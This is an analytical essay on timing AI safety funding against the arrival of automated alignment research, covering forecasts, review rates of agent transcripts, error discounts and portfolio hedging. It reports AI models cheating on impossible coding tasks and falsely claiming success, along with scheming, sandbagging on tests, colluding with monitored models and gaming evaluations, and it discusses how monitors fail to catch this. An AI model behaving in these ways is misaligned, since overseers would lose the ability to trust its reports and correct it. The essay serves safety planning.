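
If AI speeds up capabilities research well before safety research, dangerous AI could arrive before the tools have contributed much to safety. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does.

The forecast compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research. The safety areas are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight, tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned). The author scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means the factor makes it easiest for AI to speed up the work. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also gave scores, but the author's judgements counted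 for more. The averages for the two groups are as follows.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk of sabotage by misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
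| Plenty of data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Feedback matters most to the author's conclusion, because a gain in capability is much easier to measure than a gain in alignment. Capabilities research also involves more routine engineering, which AI does well. Of the ten areas, alignment theory gets the lowest overall score (4.0), and building the software that lets models act as agents gets the highest (7.4).

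The author made the forecast in about a week and asks readers to take it lightly. The weights are guesses that the author is very unsure of. The method leaves out how easily people can divide up the work, where human researchers would slow the work down, and whether researchers would move between fields. It also gives no dates. A more capable generation of AI might speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, in which case the order in which they speed up would matter little.

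The table also contains the best argument on the other side. Much safety research consists of experiments that need little compute and use existing models, so it can use a sudden supply of AI labour without waiting for more chips. Someone who expects a severe chip shortage should give that factor more weight. If its weight doubles to 5, the averages become 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities, and the order is no longer clear.

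One commenter argued that capabilities research will also lose some of its advantage in getting quick feedback. If AI can already do most tasks that take a week, developers have to give a new model longer tasks to find out whether it is better, and the results take longer to arrive. A quicker substitute might mislead them. Meanwhile, many kinds of alignment research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter accepted that this doesn't apply to efficiency research, which tries to make a model cheaper without changing its ability. The concern from the August experiment about failures that appear only over days also weakens the argument, because some safety tests will slow down for the same reason.

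The two Anthropic experiments gave safety problems the kind of clear score that capabilities research usually has, and the agents made rapid progress. If every area of safety research had feedback as good as the capabilities average of 7.5, the areas other than alignment theory would average 6.5 on the forecast author's scale, level with capabilities research. Alignment theory would rise only to 5.8, because it still depends heavily on new insight. The experiments and these rough numbers suggest that safety research is behind mainly where nobody has found a good way to score it.

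### Measurable work and conceptual work

The evidence so far suggests that useful tools for measurable safety work will arrive before dangerous AI. Agents can already reduce known failures in small models for a few dollars an hour, and no AI has yet shown that it can cause an irreversible catastrophe. The tools are less proven on the largest models, where one method failed in production training but Claude Sonnet 5 came close to Anthropic's own results. The time between useful tools and dangerous AI may also be short. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would be plenty of time for experiments that take days, but perhaps not for putting the results into practice.

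The experiments did not test conceptual work, since no agent had to decide what an aligned model should do or how anyone would recognise one. AI's record in mathematics suggests that the obstacle to such work may be the lack of a way to check original ideas, rather than an inability to have them. Neither strong tools for conceptual research nor catastrophic capabilities have clearly arrived, and the experiments can't settle which will come first.

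Tools useful for conceptual research will most likely arrive at about the same time as AI that poses a risk of loss of control. This estimate is based more on Carlsmith's argument that an AI able to take over could probably do top-level alignment research than on anything measured in 2026. AI that is dangerous through misuse could well come before useful research tools, since agents can already break into companies.

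The officer's one-year study of concealed aims includes both kinds of work. Agents could start today on training a model to lie less often on a deception benchmark. But Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish companies' production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Until someone designs a test that can, agents working on concealed aims will have no reliable score to improve.

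## How far should late research be discounted?

The earlier estimates of what later tools would produce used placeholders, assuming that safety would get half of AI labour and that half of the results would hold up. The only published measurement of safety's share is far below half. Nobody can directly measure how many results will be sound, because people miss the errors that matter most. Those errors reduce useful output, and a company that believes a false result may also release a dangerous model.

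### Why AI's errors may be harder to spot

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could unintentionally persuade people that a dangerous model is safe. The paper leaves aside agents that sabotage research on purpose. It also excludes cases where agents and people find no way to align the next model, because people would then at least know that they had failed.

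The plan proceeds one model generation at a time. Agents and human researchers study the next model and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the model is not scheming. A scheming model pursues a hidden objective. If the assessment looks good enough, the company puts the model to work, and the model then helps assess its successor.

Much of this work consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people's judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because the exact rule is hard to write down, but it isn't hard to supervise, because people are good at it. Deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a much larger one is both. Because researchers can't release a possibly dangerous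 model to see what it does, they have to use indirect measures and judge how far to trust them.

People make such mistakes without AI too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea for as long as they needed. Alignment researchers may not get that chance if they first learn that they assessed a model wrongly from what it does after release.

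Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that survive are mostly ones the judges overlook. Agents also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. For example, an agent might put "scheming test" in a file name that the model under test can see, which would reveal that it is being tested. A reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to check the file name. Later agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow, and agents at any stage can produce more work than reviewers have time to read properly.

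The problem could get worse once agents, instead of people, choose what to measure. If an agent invents a measure with a flaw that reviewers miss, every later study that tries to improve scores on that measure will have the same flaw.

Today's models do produce false results. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to company reports that Bowkis and colleagues cite. But the companies caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how often false results get past reviewers.

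### Ten results that count as little more than one

An assessment can be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they all fail.

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. It has ten tests, which always pass a safe model. All ten rely on one theory, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the theory is right, each test has an independent 10% chance of missing a schemer. If the theory is wrong, every test passes every model. Each test therefore has a 28% chance of missing a schemer, and the paper on each test reports that figure correctly.

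After the model passes one test, the chance that it is scheming falls from 50% to 22%. After ten passes it is still 17%, because a schemer would have a 20% chance of passing all ten. Treating the passes as independent evidence would wrongly put the chance at about three in a million. Another hundred tests based on the same theory would hardly lower the 17%, but a single extra test that missed schemers just as often and didn't depend on the theory would lower it to 5%.

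Results can be linked in ways other than a shared theory. Copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, and human reviewers share biases. A group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them look related. A company could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

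### Can checkable research help with the rest?

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks people can first automate the research they know how to check, then use it to help automate the rest.

He sorts research by how people judge it. Some work has a single score to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. Most science has no such score, but researchers can test an interpretation with further experiments, and mathematicians can check a proof. Conceptual research, in his sense, offers none of these checks, so people can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy, and they often keep disagreeing.

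Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Companies will also want AI that does reliable work in fields such as biology, so they have commercial reasons to get better at checking that work. Alignment researchers could borrow their methods. He admits that this help might come too late if AI automates AI research well before it automates other sciences.

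Once agents could do experimental alignment research as well as top human experts, they could run large numbers of experiments on ways to help people judge difficult arguments. They could also examine what happens inside the AIs that produce the arguments, and test whether an AI that is careful on checkable tasks stays careful on tasks that can't be checked. People might then have reason to trust an AI's conceptual work without being able to check every step.

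One reader of the essay doubted that experiments are so easy to judge. The reader had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long certain neurotransmitters in the brain take to be reabsorbed. Repeating both experiments would probably just confirm both figures. The reader thought one experiment had measured something other than reabsorption, and somebody has to think of that possibility before anyone can test it.

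This is still checkable research by Carlsmith's definition, because further experiments could test the suspicion. The reader answered that people can check an AI's claim that a study has a gap, but not its claim that nothing is missing. That is a good reason not to rely on AI reviewers alone, although human reviewers can't prove that nothing is missing either.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on a good deal. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to fit many kinds of evidence together. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research problems with known answers to test methods of checking research, which is the sort of experiment Carlsmith wants to automate.

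Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how much conceptual work people need to do before they can trust the first expert-level AI researcher. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building it mainly takes much more experimental work, and that people can do the conceptual part without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues think the experiments require difficult judgements throughout, starting with which behaviours to test for, and that even careful people are likely to make mistakes when they combine the results. Existing oversight methods split a hard question into smaller ones and combine the answers. That works for the steps of a proof, but no existing method deals well with pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

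Experiments could narrow this disagreement. If people working with AI agents could reliably identify the flaws in finished projects without knowing the outcomes, Carlsmith's plan would look safer, though they might still fail with AI more capable than any they had practised on. Until there is better evidence, the foundation officer should base the discount for late work on how people will check it. The discount can be modest for a method that improves a well-understood score, but should be large for AI-produced evidence that a model has no concealed aims.

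### When a wrong result is worse than none

The simplest way to allow for errors in the two-period model is to lower the research multiplier, *m*. If *m* is 10 and half the results are wrong, the officer could use 5 instead. But this treats a wrong result as worth nothing, which is true only if nobody acts on it.

Suppose that the officer holds the whole budget. If the tools arrive in time, there is a chance *e* that the later work contains an error nobody notices, and that a company therefore releases a dangerous model it would otherwise have kept back. Call the damage *L*, measured in units of present research. If there is no such error, the later work is worth *m*, as before. The expected value of holding the money is then:

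*q*((1 − *e*)*m* − *eL*)

Spending the budget now is worth 1. With *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 10, the limits on *e* are as follows.

| Damage from a false result (*L*) | Spending now is better if *e* is above | Holding does more harm than good if *e* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | Never |
| 100 | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.85% | 0.99% |

The officer can tolerate many errors if they only waste effort, but if an error can lead to a disaster, a chance of a few per cent can make late research worse than none. Whether holding the money does net harm depends on how *eL* compares with *m*, so when errors are rare, halving the error rate helps about as much as doubling the power of the tools. This is a strong argument against dropping human checks to save time during a short window, even though dropping them might produce a larger number of sound results.

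The calculation unfairly counts the harm of misleading results only against late research, though present research can also mislead people. The damage from a false result also depends on what the company would have done without it. A company determined to keep up with its rivals might release the model whatever the evidence, in which case false reassurance changes little. It does the most damage at a careful company that would otherwise have held the model back.

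People can reduce *e* by treating good and bad news differently. If an agent reports that a model is hiding something, researchers can look for the behaviour and confirm it, but if it reports that the model is safe, they should seek evidence from methods that don't share the agent's assumptions. In the officer's study of concealed aims, researchers would use the later tools freely to search for deception but would not rely on them alone to conclude that there is none.

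### How much do people check?

People now look at very little of what agents do inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research estimate from OpenAI's reports that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions are sent for review.

People at Anthropic appear to review an even smaller share of transcripts. These figures cover only its most-used internal platform, where AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. That is one or two in every thousand, so the agents must produce some 50 to 100 million a week. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in every one to two million overall.

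The reviewers look for misbehaviour rather than research mistakes, so these numbers don't measure how many scientific results people check. An engineer who gives an agent a task presumably reads the answer, but someone who reads only the answer would miss an error in the work behind it, such as the revealing file name.

Human review of a tiny share of the agents' work would be enough if the monitors passed on everything that mattered. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, and they know of no published test of the human reviewers who check what the monitors pass on. They suggest planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many both the monitors and the reviewers miss. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Such a test would give planners a first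 estimate of the error rate, but only for the kinds of flaw that were planted.

Putting a person in charge of a decision may not help much either. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people used an AI agent with secret instructions to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Reviewers can also fall behind. A team reading 50 transcripts a week would need nearly two years to review 5,000 flagged transcripts, and would read fewer than 500 in two months. A company could speed up the review in an emergency, but perhaps not by enough.

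### How much AI labour will go to safety?

Michael Dickens, who built one of the early models of safety spending, expects companies to use AI researchers much as they use human ones, most of whom work on making AI more capable and only a small share on alignment. He asks why companies don't put most of their people on alignment now, if it would make sense to put most human-level AIs on it later. He expects that when one company has human-level AI, its nearest rival will be a few months behind at most, so the leader will again decide that it can't afford to slow down.

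A company might answer that today's models are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when models get close to dangerous. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies weren't already behaving recklessly. Dickens thinks a company that plans to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now.

Greenblatt replied that the share of resources spent on alignment may not have to change. If a company spends 5% on alignment now and still spends 5% when it has human-level AI, its alignment workforce will have become far more powerful just as the problem gets harder. He doesn't claim that this will be enough, since that depends on how hard the two kinds of research are, and he expects a larger share to keep improving the chance of success. Keeping pace also wouldn't help much if alignment research is already too far behind.

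Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if the companies' plan failed, the most likely reason would be that they put too small a share of their AI labour on safety. A company might have AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people and put only 100 of them on safety. Over a year, that would add about 1% to all AI safety work done since 2001, based on the middle estimate of that work. A share of 6% would add 60%. Cotra thought companies would do better to raise the share steadily as AI improves, because large organisations struggle to change direction suddenly.

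When Cotra spoke in October 2025, no company had said what fraction of its AI labour would go to safety at that stage. That still seems to be true, with one possible exception. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policies, noted in May that OpenAI's safety standards mention giving 20% of computing power to safety, but found no description of how OpenAI would measure or report this. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team the same fraction in 2023, so the passage may only repeat that promise.

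Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Publishing this measurement is useful, but it doesn't commit the company to anything. That week may not be typical. Safety's share of AI labour could also be higher than its share of computing power, because many safety experiments run on small models. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was at one point going to verify how much computing power the company used for safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped midway.

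If research runs 20 times faster for one year and half the results are sound, a 6% share would cut later output from 5 years' worth of present work to 0.6 years' worth, which is less than people would produce in that year at today's pace.

Several proposals would raise safety's share of computing power. The forum writer ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants companies to promise a quarter of their computing power to safety shortly before AI overtakes top human experts. The figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs, and ptd calls it "obviously, not enough". Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share that goes to capabilities research and have independent auditors verify how companies use their chips. In their example, a company cuts capabilities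 research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Most of the computing power this frees goes to customers.

Any such rule needs a definition of safety work that companies can't easily get around. For example, making an agent follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than fail to count research that speeds up AI. Cotra doubts that regulators yet have the technical knowledge to enforce a fixed share.

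Companies could promise a fixed share of their resources to safety before they know how well safety research will go. In Gan's model of an AI company, committing that early has little downside unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

This discount doesn't apply to the foundation's own money. If companies neglect safety, the officer has more reason to save, because there will be less free AI labour doing the same work. With *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 10, saving stops being worthwhile once the tools would give the field 21 times as much research as it would otherwise have. On Finnveden's larger estimate of AI labour, a company that gave 6% of that labour to safety would reach that level in under two months, while one that gave 0.1% would take about nine years.

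Saved money is useful only if someone will sell the officer AI labour. Cotra expects competition to keep the best models on sale at first, but warns that a company with a long lead might withhold its best models, or charge a very high price because it could use the same chips to build better AI. A foundation can protect itself against higher prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers, but neither would give it access to a model that the developer refuses to sell.

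## Which work should be done now, and which can wait?

The foundation officer doesn't have to defer all safety work or none of it. Two projects in the same field, with similar staff and budgets, may have quite different best dates. Five questions help to sort them:

- Do people need the result before they can safely use the first AI research tools?
- Does the work take a lot of calendar time, however many people or agents do it?
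- Would it make the later tools more productive?
- Would the early tools do it badly?
- Would it pay off even if the tools came too late?

A project can wait if the answer to all five questions is no. A yes to the question about safe use is almost enough on its own to justify doing the project now, because without that work people would have to leave the tools idle or trust them blindly. A yes to the question about late tools is a strong reason to do it now only if the work would noticeably reduce the danger, since almost any finished research would be of some use if the tools came late.

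One AI safety researcher came to similar questions by doubting whether their own work on interpretability and on detecting unusual activity inside models should be done now. Future AI could probably do much of that work, and people might not need the results to use the first such AI safely. If both are true, the researcher reasoned, the work should wait until AI can speed it up. Until then, it would be better to develop methods for using those early systems safely, such as tests of whether a company's safeguards would hold against a model trying to get around them. It would also be worth doing work that early AI will do poorly and that later systems will depend on.

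Some work of this second kind also makes later automation possible. For example, it may be hard to use AI to define a good explanation of a model's behaviour, but once people have a definition they trust, they can safely let AI search for explanations that meet it. A reader of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* made a similar point about theory, and wanted people to look for problems that are difficult to speed up now but that a few years of hard work could make easy to speed up.

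The table gives rough answers for seven kinds of work. They are judgements, and "no" includes "hardly at all".

| Work | Needed for safe use | Takes long | Helps the tools | Early AI does it badly | Pays off if the tools are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether a model is trustworthy | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Benchmarks and datasets for AI researchers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
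| Conceptual research | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if finished |
| Routine interpretability experiments | No | No | No | No | No |
| Training people | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Law and institutions | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Preparing to spend saved money | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

### What has to be ready before a new model arrives

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes what a company should have ready before it finishes training a model that could do safety work. The company needs a way to tell whether the model is deliberately doing badly on tests, as well as tests for serious misalignment and for whether the model would collude with another model it is supposed to watch. It also needs tasks for the model, such as attacking other models to find their weaknesses. If the new model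 passes the tests, the company can then put it to work the day it arrives, monitored by a model the company already trusts.

The order in which researchers develop these methods matters because one missing test can delay all the work that depends on it. A model that realises it is being tested can behave well just for the test, so researchers need ways to measure or reduce that awareness before they rely on any test of the model's aims. A company also needs a reason to trust a model before using it to monitor another. With a two-month window, a company that started building a missing test on the first day might have little time left to use it.

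AI can help build the tests. Hobbhahn thinks that writing tests is a narrower skill than AI research, and that specialised AI could maintain millions of good tests at least a model generation before AI can automate AI research. People would still decide which threats to test for. So the officer should pay people now to work out what a model with concealed aims would do differently, and leave AI to produce thousands of variations of the tests.

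### Automating a procedure and automating research

Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people designed, such as writing test questions to a set pattern or labelling the features that researchers find inside a model. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas. In spring 2025, he thought many safety procedures were ready to be automated but was much more sceptical about automating research. AI agents have since devised and tested their own methods on problems with a clear score, so that judgement is partly out of date, but the distinction still helps a planner decide what to prepare.

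To prepare for automating procedures, researchers can build the whole pipeline now, then plug in each new model and get better results at once. Code editors that run on language models already improve this way. To prepare for automating research, they can write down well-defined projects and decide how to judge the results. Hobbhahn suggests that in fields where many projects can run side by side, researchers might spend a good part of their time writing proposals instead of carrying them out. Writing proposals in advance helps less where each project depends on the one before.

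Hobbhahn expects AI as good as the top human researchers to make almost all of this groundwork obsolete, but values it for the head start of a few months or years. Even a few months can make a large difference. Suppose it takes three months to set up the agents' software, data and scoring. If the window for using the agents is 12 months, having everything ready beforehand increases the useful time from nine months to 12. If the window is four months, the useful time increases from one month to four. One commenter who was trying to start an organisation for this purpose thought the full set-up could take more than two years.

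Hobbhahn also proposes a way to fund such work that suits an officer who is holding money. A new group would get $2.5 million, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs. Each run would use twice as much computing power as the one before, with the first costing about $6,300 and the last $200,000. If safety improved predictably with each doubling, the funder would pay for larger runs; otherwise, the group would close or try something else. The officer would learn from the series whether a method can turn a large sum into safety quickly, which anyone saving for a short window needs to know.

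### Routine experiments

Interpretability work ranges widely in difficulty. Hobbhahn's easiest example involves sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Researchers can try different mathematical functions in an autoencoder and see which works best. This takes execution but hardly any insight, so agents will soon be able to do it. Inventing a better way to label the features and comparing it rigorously with the old way is harder. A completely new approach to interpretability is the hardest, and Hobbhahn expects it to be much harder for AI than a typical capabilities project. To prepare for that work, people have to figure out how they would recognise a better approach, which he notes they have struggled to do for about five years.

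The simple variations can wait, or the officer can pay for agents to run them now. David Demitri Africa reports that LASR and FAR, two groups that do safety research outside the AI companies, have early schemes for automating their projects. Agents are likely to overtake a team that hires people mainly to run such variations.

Another researcher looked back at five papers they had worked on in 2024 and judged that half had been badly timed. One of the badly timed papers came out of a competition in attacking and defending language models. Most of the effort had gone into building the platform, and the findings depended on models that were soon out of date, so the same study would have taken less effort and been more relevant in 2026. Another paper, which exposed a weakness in models already in use, was well timed because a warning about a security flaw loses its value if attackers find the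 flaw first.

The researcher who doubted the timing of their own interpretability work gave two reasons not to leave too much to future AI. New concepts are hard to develop without working with real models, so some experiments may be worth doing by hand even though AI could soon do them faster. Forecasts of what AI will automate first are also unreliable, so a sensible mix of projects might not differ much from one chosen without considering automation. A commenter added that doing the work by hand may give people the experience they need to automate it.

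The first of these reasons supports fewer experiments than it might seem to. As the researcher acknowledged, a team that runs experiments to sharpen a concept will choose different ones, and probably fewer, than a team whose product is the experiments. Unreliable forecasts are a better argument for caution about postponing work, especially work that would be hard to restart. The officer can safely postpone routine runs even if the forecast proves wrong, but should think longer before closing a laboratory.

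The officer's study of concealed aims includes both kinds of work. The officer should decide now what evidence would distinguish a model with concealed aims from an honest one, and run a few experiments to try the idea out. Repeating the test that works best on forty more models can wait.

### Unfinished theories

Conceptual research does well on most of the questions but may take too long. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argues for starting anyway because later AI could continue an unfinished agenda. He mainly has in mind agent foundations, which studies what it means for any system to have goals and make decisions. Working on such a theory now would let people give the AI more exact instructions and judge whether it was making progress.

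However, somebody has to choose to pursue the theory. One reader of Nesov's post pointed out that company leaders will decide what their agents work on, so supporters of an unpopular theory should spend some of their time making it credible to those leaders, or their work may be wasted. Another replied that outside researchers can use public models themselves, as long as at least one leading company keeps selling access. A further objection was that companies may keep most of their computing power for their own research once that research speeds up. An outsider with the right prompt may then have no access to a model powerful enough to use it.

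A more sceptical reader guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, even allowing for AI's help. Theory also takes time away from tests and policy, and a mistaken theory might do harm by misdirecting AI. A planner who accepts that guess should fund an unfinished theory only if finishing it would be worth at least ten times as much as the best short project. People can reduce the risk of misdirection by giving the AI several rival theories, each with the best arguments against it.

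Leaving theory until last is also risky. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post feared that if AI automated only the experimental side of alignment, developers might begin recursive self-improvement without any theory that would hold for superintelligence. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic. If it is right, much of the theory could wait until automated experiments can help, though people would still have to decide what those experiments should measure.

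A reader of Nesov's post concluded that researchers with little time should start with the hard part. They should look for a way to check whether an approach is right, and for early evidence of whether it could work at all. Both would help the AI that later takes over the work, and the evidence might keep it from continuing with a hopeless idea.

### Work that takes time whoever does it

When Cotra discussed preparation with 80,000 Hours, she started with what AI will still be comparatively bad at when it can automate AI research. By then, she argued, it will think faster than people and understand the situation better than anyone can today, so people should concentrate beforehand on things that take a long time to set up, such as physical infrastructure. Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, gives the examples of stockpiles of protective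 equipment, vaccine factories and systems for detecting new pathogens. Even if an AI could design an excellent mask in a minute, somebody would still have to make billions of them.

Social consensus also forms slowly. Cotra thinks an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down needs years to become familiar enough that leaders would consider it in an emergency and think to ask AI to work out the details. Governments also need to adopt AI themselves, because red tape could leave regulators with far less capable tools than the companies they regulate.

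Hobbhahn adds that some work inside companies is slow. Improving the physical security of computers can take months or years, as can moving a start-up's habits closer to a military attitude to security. If a safety method requires changes to how a company trains its largest models, its supporters need to persuade the company's leaders before everyone is competing for the same chips.

New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, shows how long a law can take. It was still a bill when Cotra gave the interview in October 2025, and it takes effect more than 14 months later, on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A law that took this long would take effect after a one-year window had closed, even if legislators began discussing it on the first day.

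AI also can't speed up the collection of some data. A reader of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* gave the example of ageing research, much of which involves tracking slow changes in people's bodies. The more years of measurements scientists collect, the more data AI will have to analyse. Safety researchers could similarly keep records that no later tool could recreate, such as how models behave over months of real use, how often reviewers miss problems, and which warnings companies ignore.

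Training people takes a long time too, and Ord counted it among the kinds of work best done early. How early depends on what the training is for. Ord writes for Forethought that Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. An officer who began something similar today would be counting on dangerous AI arriving late. A year spent teaching experienced scientists to find flaws in research by AI agents could produce benefits much sooner, and the scientists would still be useful if the agents never arrived.

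### Preparing to spend saved money

Money a foundation saves for future AI research tools may do little, even if the tools arrive in time, unless the foundation has prepared to spend it. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, she was an adviser at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, where more than 80% of grant money paid people's salaries. She expected that within a few years most of it might go to AI labour instead. Under the usual process, a junior staff member found a promising grant and persuaded a manager, who persuaded someone more senior, through as many as four layers. That process would be a poor way to approve a billion dollars of automated research.

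Cotra also agreed that a foundation might hesitate for too long. Its leaders could see early signs of an intelligence explosion, spend $10 billion, and find that the signs had been misleading. AI might also become very good at technical safety research while remaining poor at grantmaking. The foundation's staff would then be unable to tell from their own work that it was the right time to spend heavily in a few fields.

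Several of the preparations she suggests cost little. The foundation can track its spending on AI labour separately, so that staff notice if AI's share of spending isn't rising as the models improve. It can repeatedly test whether AI can do its grantees' work. If AI proves especially good at mathematical research, the foundation can move some of its technical grants towards mathematical approaches. It could also decide in advance what evidence would release the first part of the money, and who could approve the release within a week.

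Access to the models may be harder to prepare for than their price. Even a foundation that owned chips would need a deal with a developer to run the latest model on them. Cotra expects competition to keep the best models on sale at first, based on a guess that the leading companies will then be within a month of one another. But one reader of Nesov's post noted that if progress speeds up enough, a 90-day lead could become as large as the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Outsiders using a model a few months old would then be far behind. The same reader wanted safety groups to arrange now for a company to give early access to researchers it trusts. An officer who can't get such a promise should save less.

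### A portfolio for four cases

The right mix of work also depends on whether the tools come in time and whether alignment is easy or hard, which gives four cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the field has a budget of 12 units. A unit spent on direct research now buys one unit of research. A unit saved buys 10 if the tools come in time and nothing if they don't. Spending 4 units on groundwork raises that 10 to 20. Success takes 1 unit of research if alignment is easy and 130 if it is hard. The tools have a 70% chance of coming in time, and alignment has a 50% chance of being easy either way.

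| Direct research, groundwork, saved | In time, easy | In time, hard | Too late, easy | Too late, hard | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 12 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails | 35% |
| 12, 0, 0 | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | 50% |
| 1, 0, 11 | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | 50% |
| 0, 4, 8 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | 70% |
| 1, 4, 7 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | 85% |

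If the tools come in time and alignment is easy, any of these plans works. If alignment is hard, the field needs both groundwork and savings, because saving all 12 units without doing groundwork would buy only 120 units of research. Direct research matters only when alignment is easy and the tools are late. In that case one unit is enough, so spending all 12 units on research today does no better than spending 1 and saving 11.

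The example assumes that people can tell whether to trust the tools. Without tests for that, the successes in the "in time" columns would be in doubt, so those tests have to come before the other groundwork.

If alignment is hard and the tools are late, no division of the money helps, because even 12 units of present research fall far short of the 130 needed. The only useful response is to make that case less likely by lengthening the window. Suppose the field finds a thirteenth unit and spends it on laws and agreements to slow the most dangerous AI development, with a one-in-five chance that this gives the tools enough time. The chance of success under the best plan in the table then rises from 85% to 88%. Spending the extra unit on research, groundwork or savings would add nothing in this example.

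### Objections to hedging

As in the earlier threshold case, a hedge can take money from a plan that needs all of it. If hard alignment takes 150 units instead of 130, the plan with one unit of direct research produces only 141 when the tools come in time, so its chance of success drops to 50%. The plan without that unit produces 160 and still has a 70% chance. A planner unsure whether the figure is 130 or 150 should keep the hedge if 150 is less than about 43% likely. Hedges can also be too small. Half a unit of direct research would achieve nothing in the example, and real projects have minimum sizes too, so a field does better to complete a few hedges than to start many it can't finish.

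It would also be a mistake for each researcher to copy the field's whole portfolio. Somebody who spent one day a week on each of five kinds of work would probably do all of them badly. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares the problem to a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for more than ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to build them, but the same people needn't work on both.

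Specialising works only if somebody checks that the separate efforts make sense together. A foundation can check this better than a single researcher because it sees proposals from many groups. A research lead can reasonably put the entire team on tests of trustworthiness, but the foundation's officer should ask who is doing the other safety work.

Others may already have paid for the hedge, which is the one unit of research that easy alignment needs. If so, the plan with 4 units of groundwork and 8 of savings succeeds in the same three cases as the best plan in the table, and a funder can avoid duplicating that work. But a company's unpublished test doesn't help anyone outside the company, and a finding about last year's models may not apply to the next ones. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their models reliable, but fewer reasons to fund outside checks or work on laws that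 would slow them down. An officer who wants to rely on others should find out which projects they have finished and published.

Several hedges may fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for alignment techniques. Developers increasingly plan to use several layers of protection, assuming that one will hold if another fails. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven ways techniques can fail, to see how far the weaknesses overlap. If every technique failed under exactly the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one.

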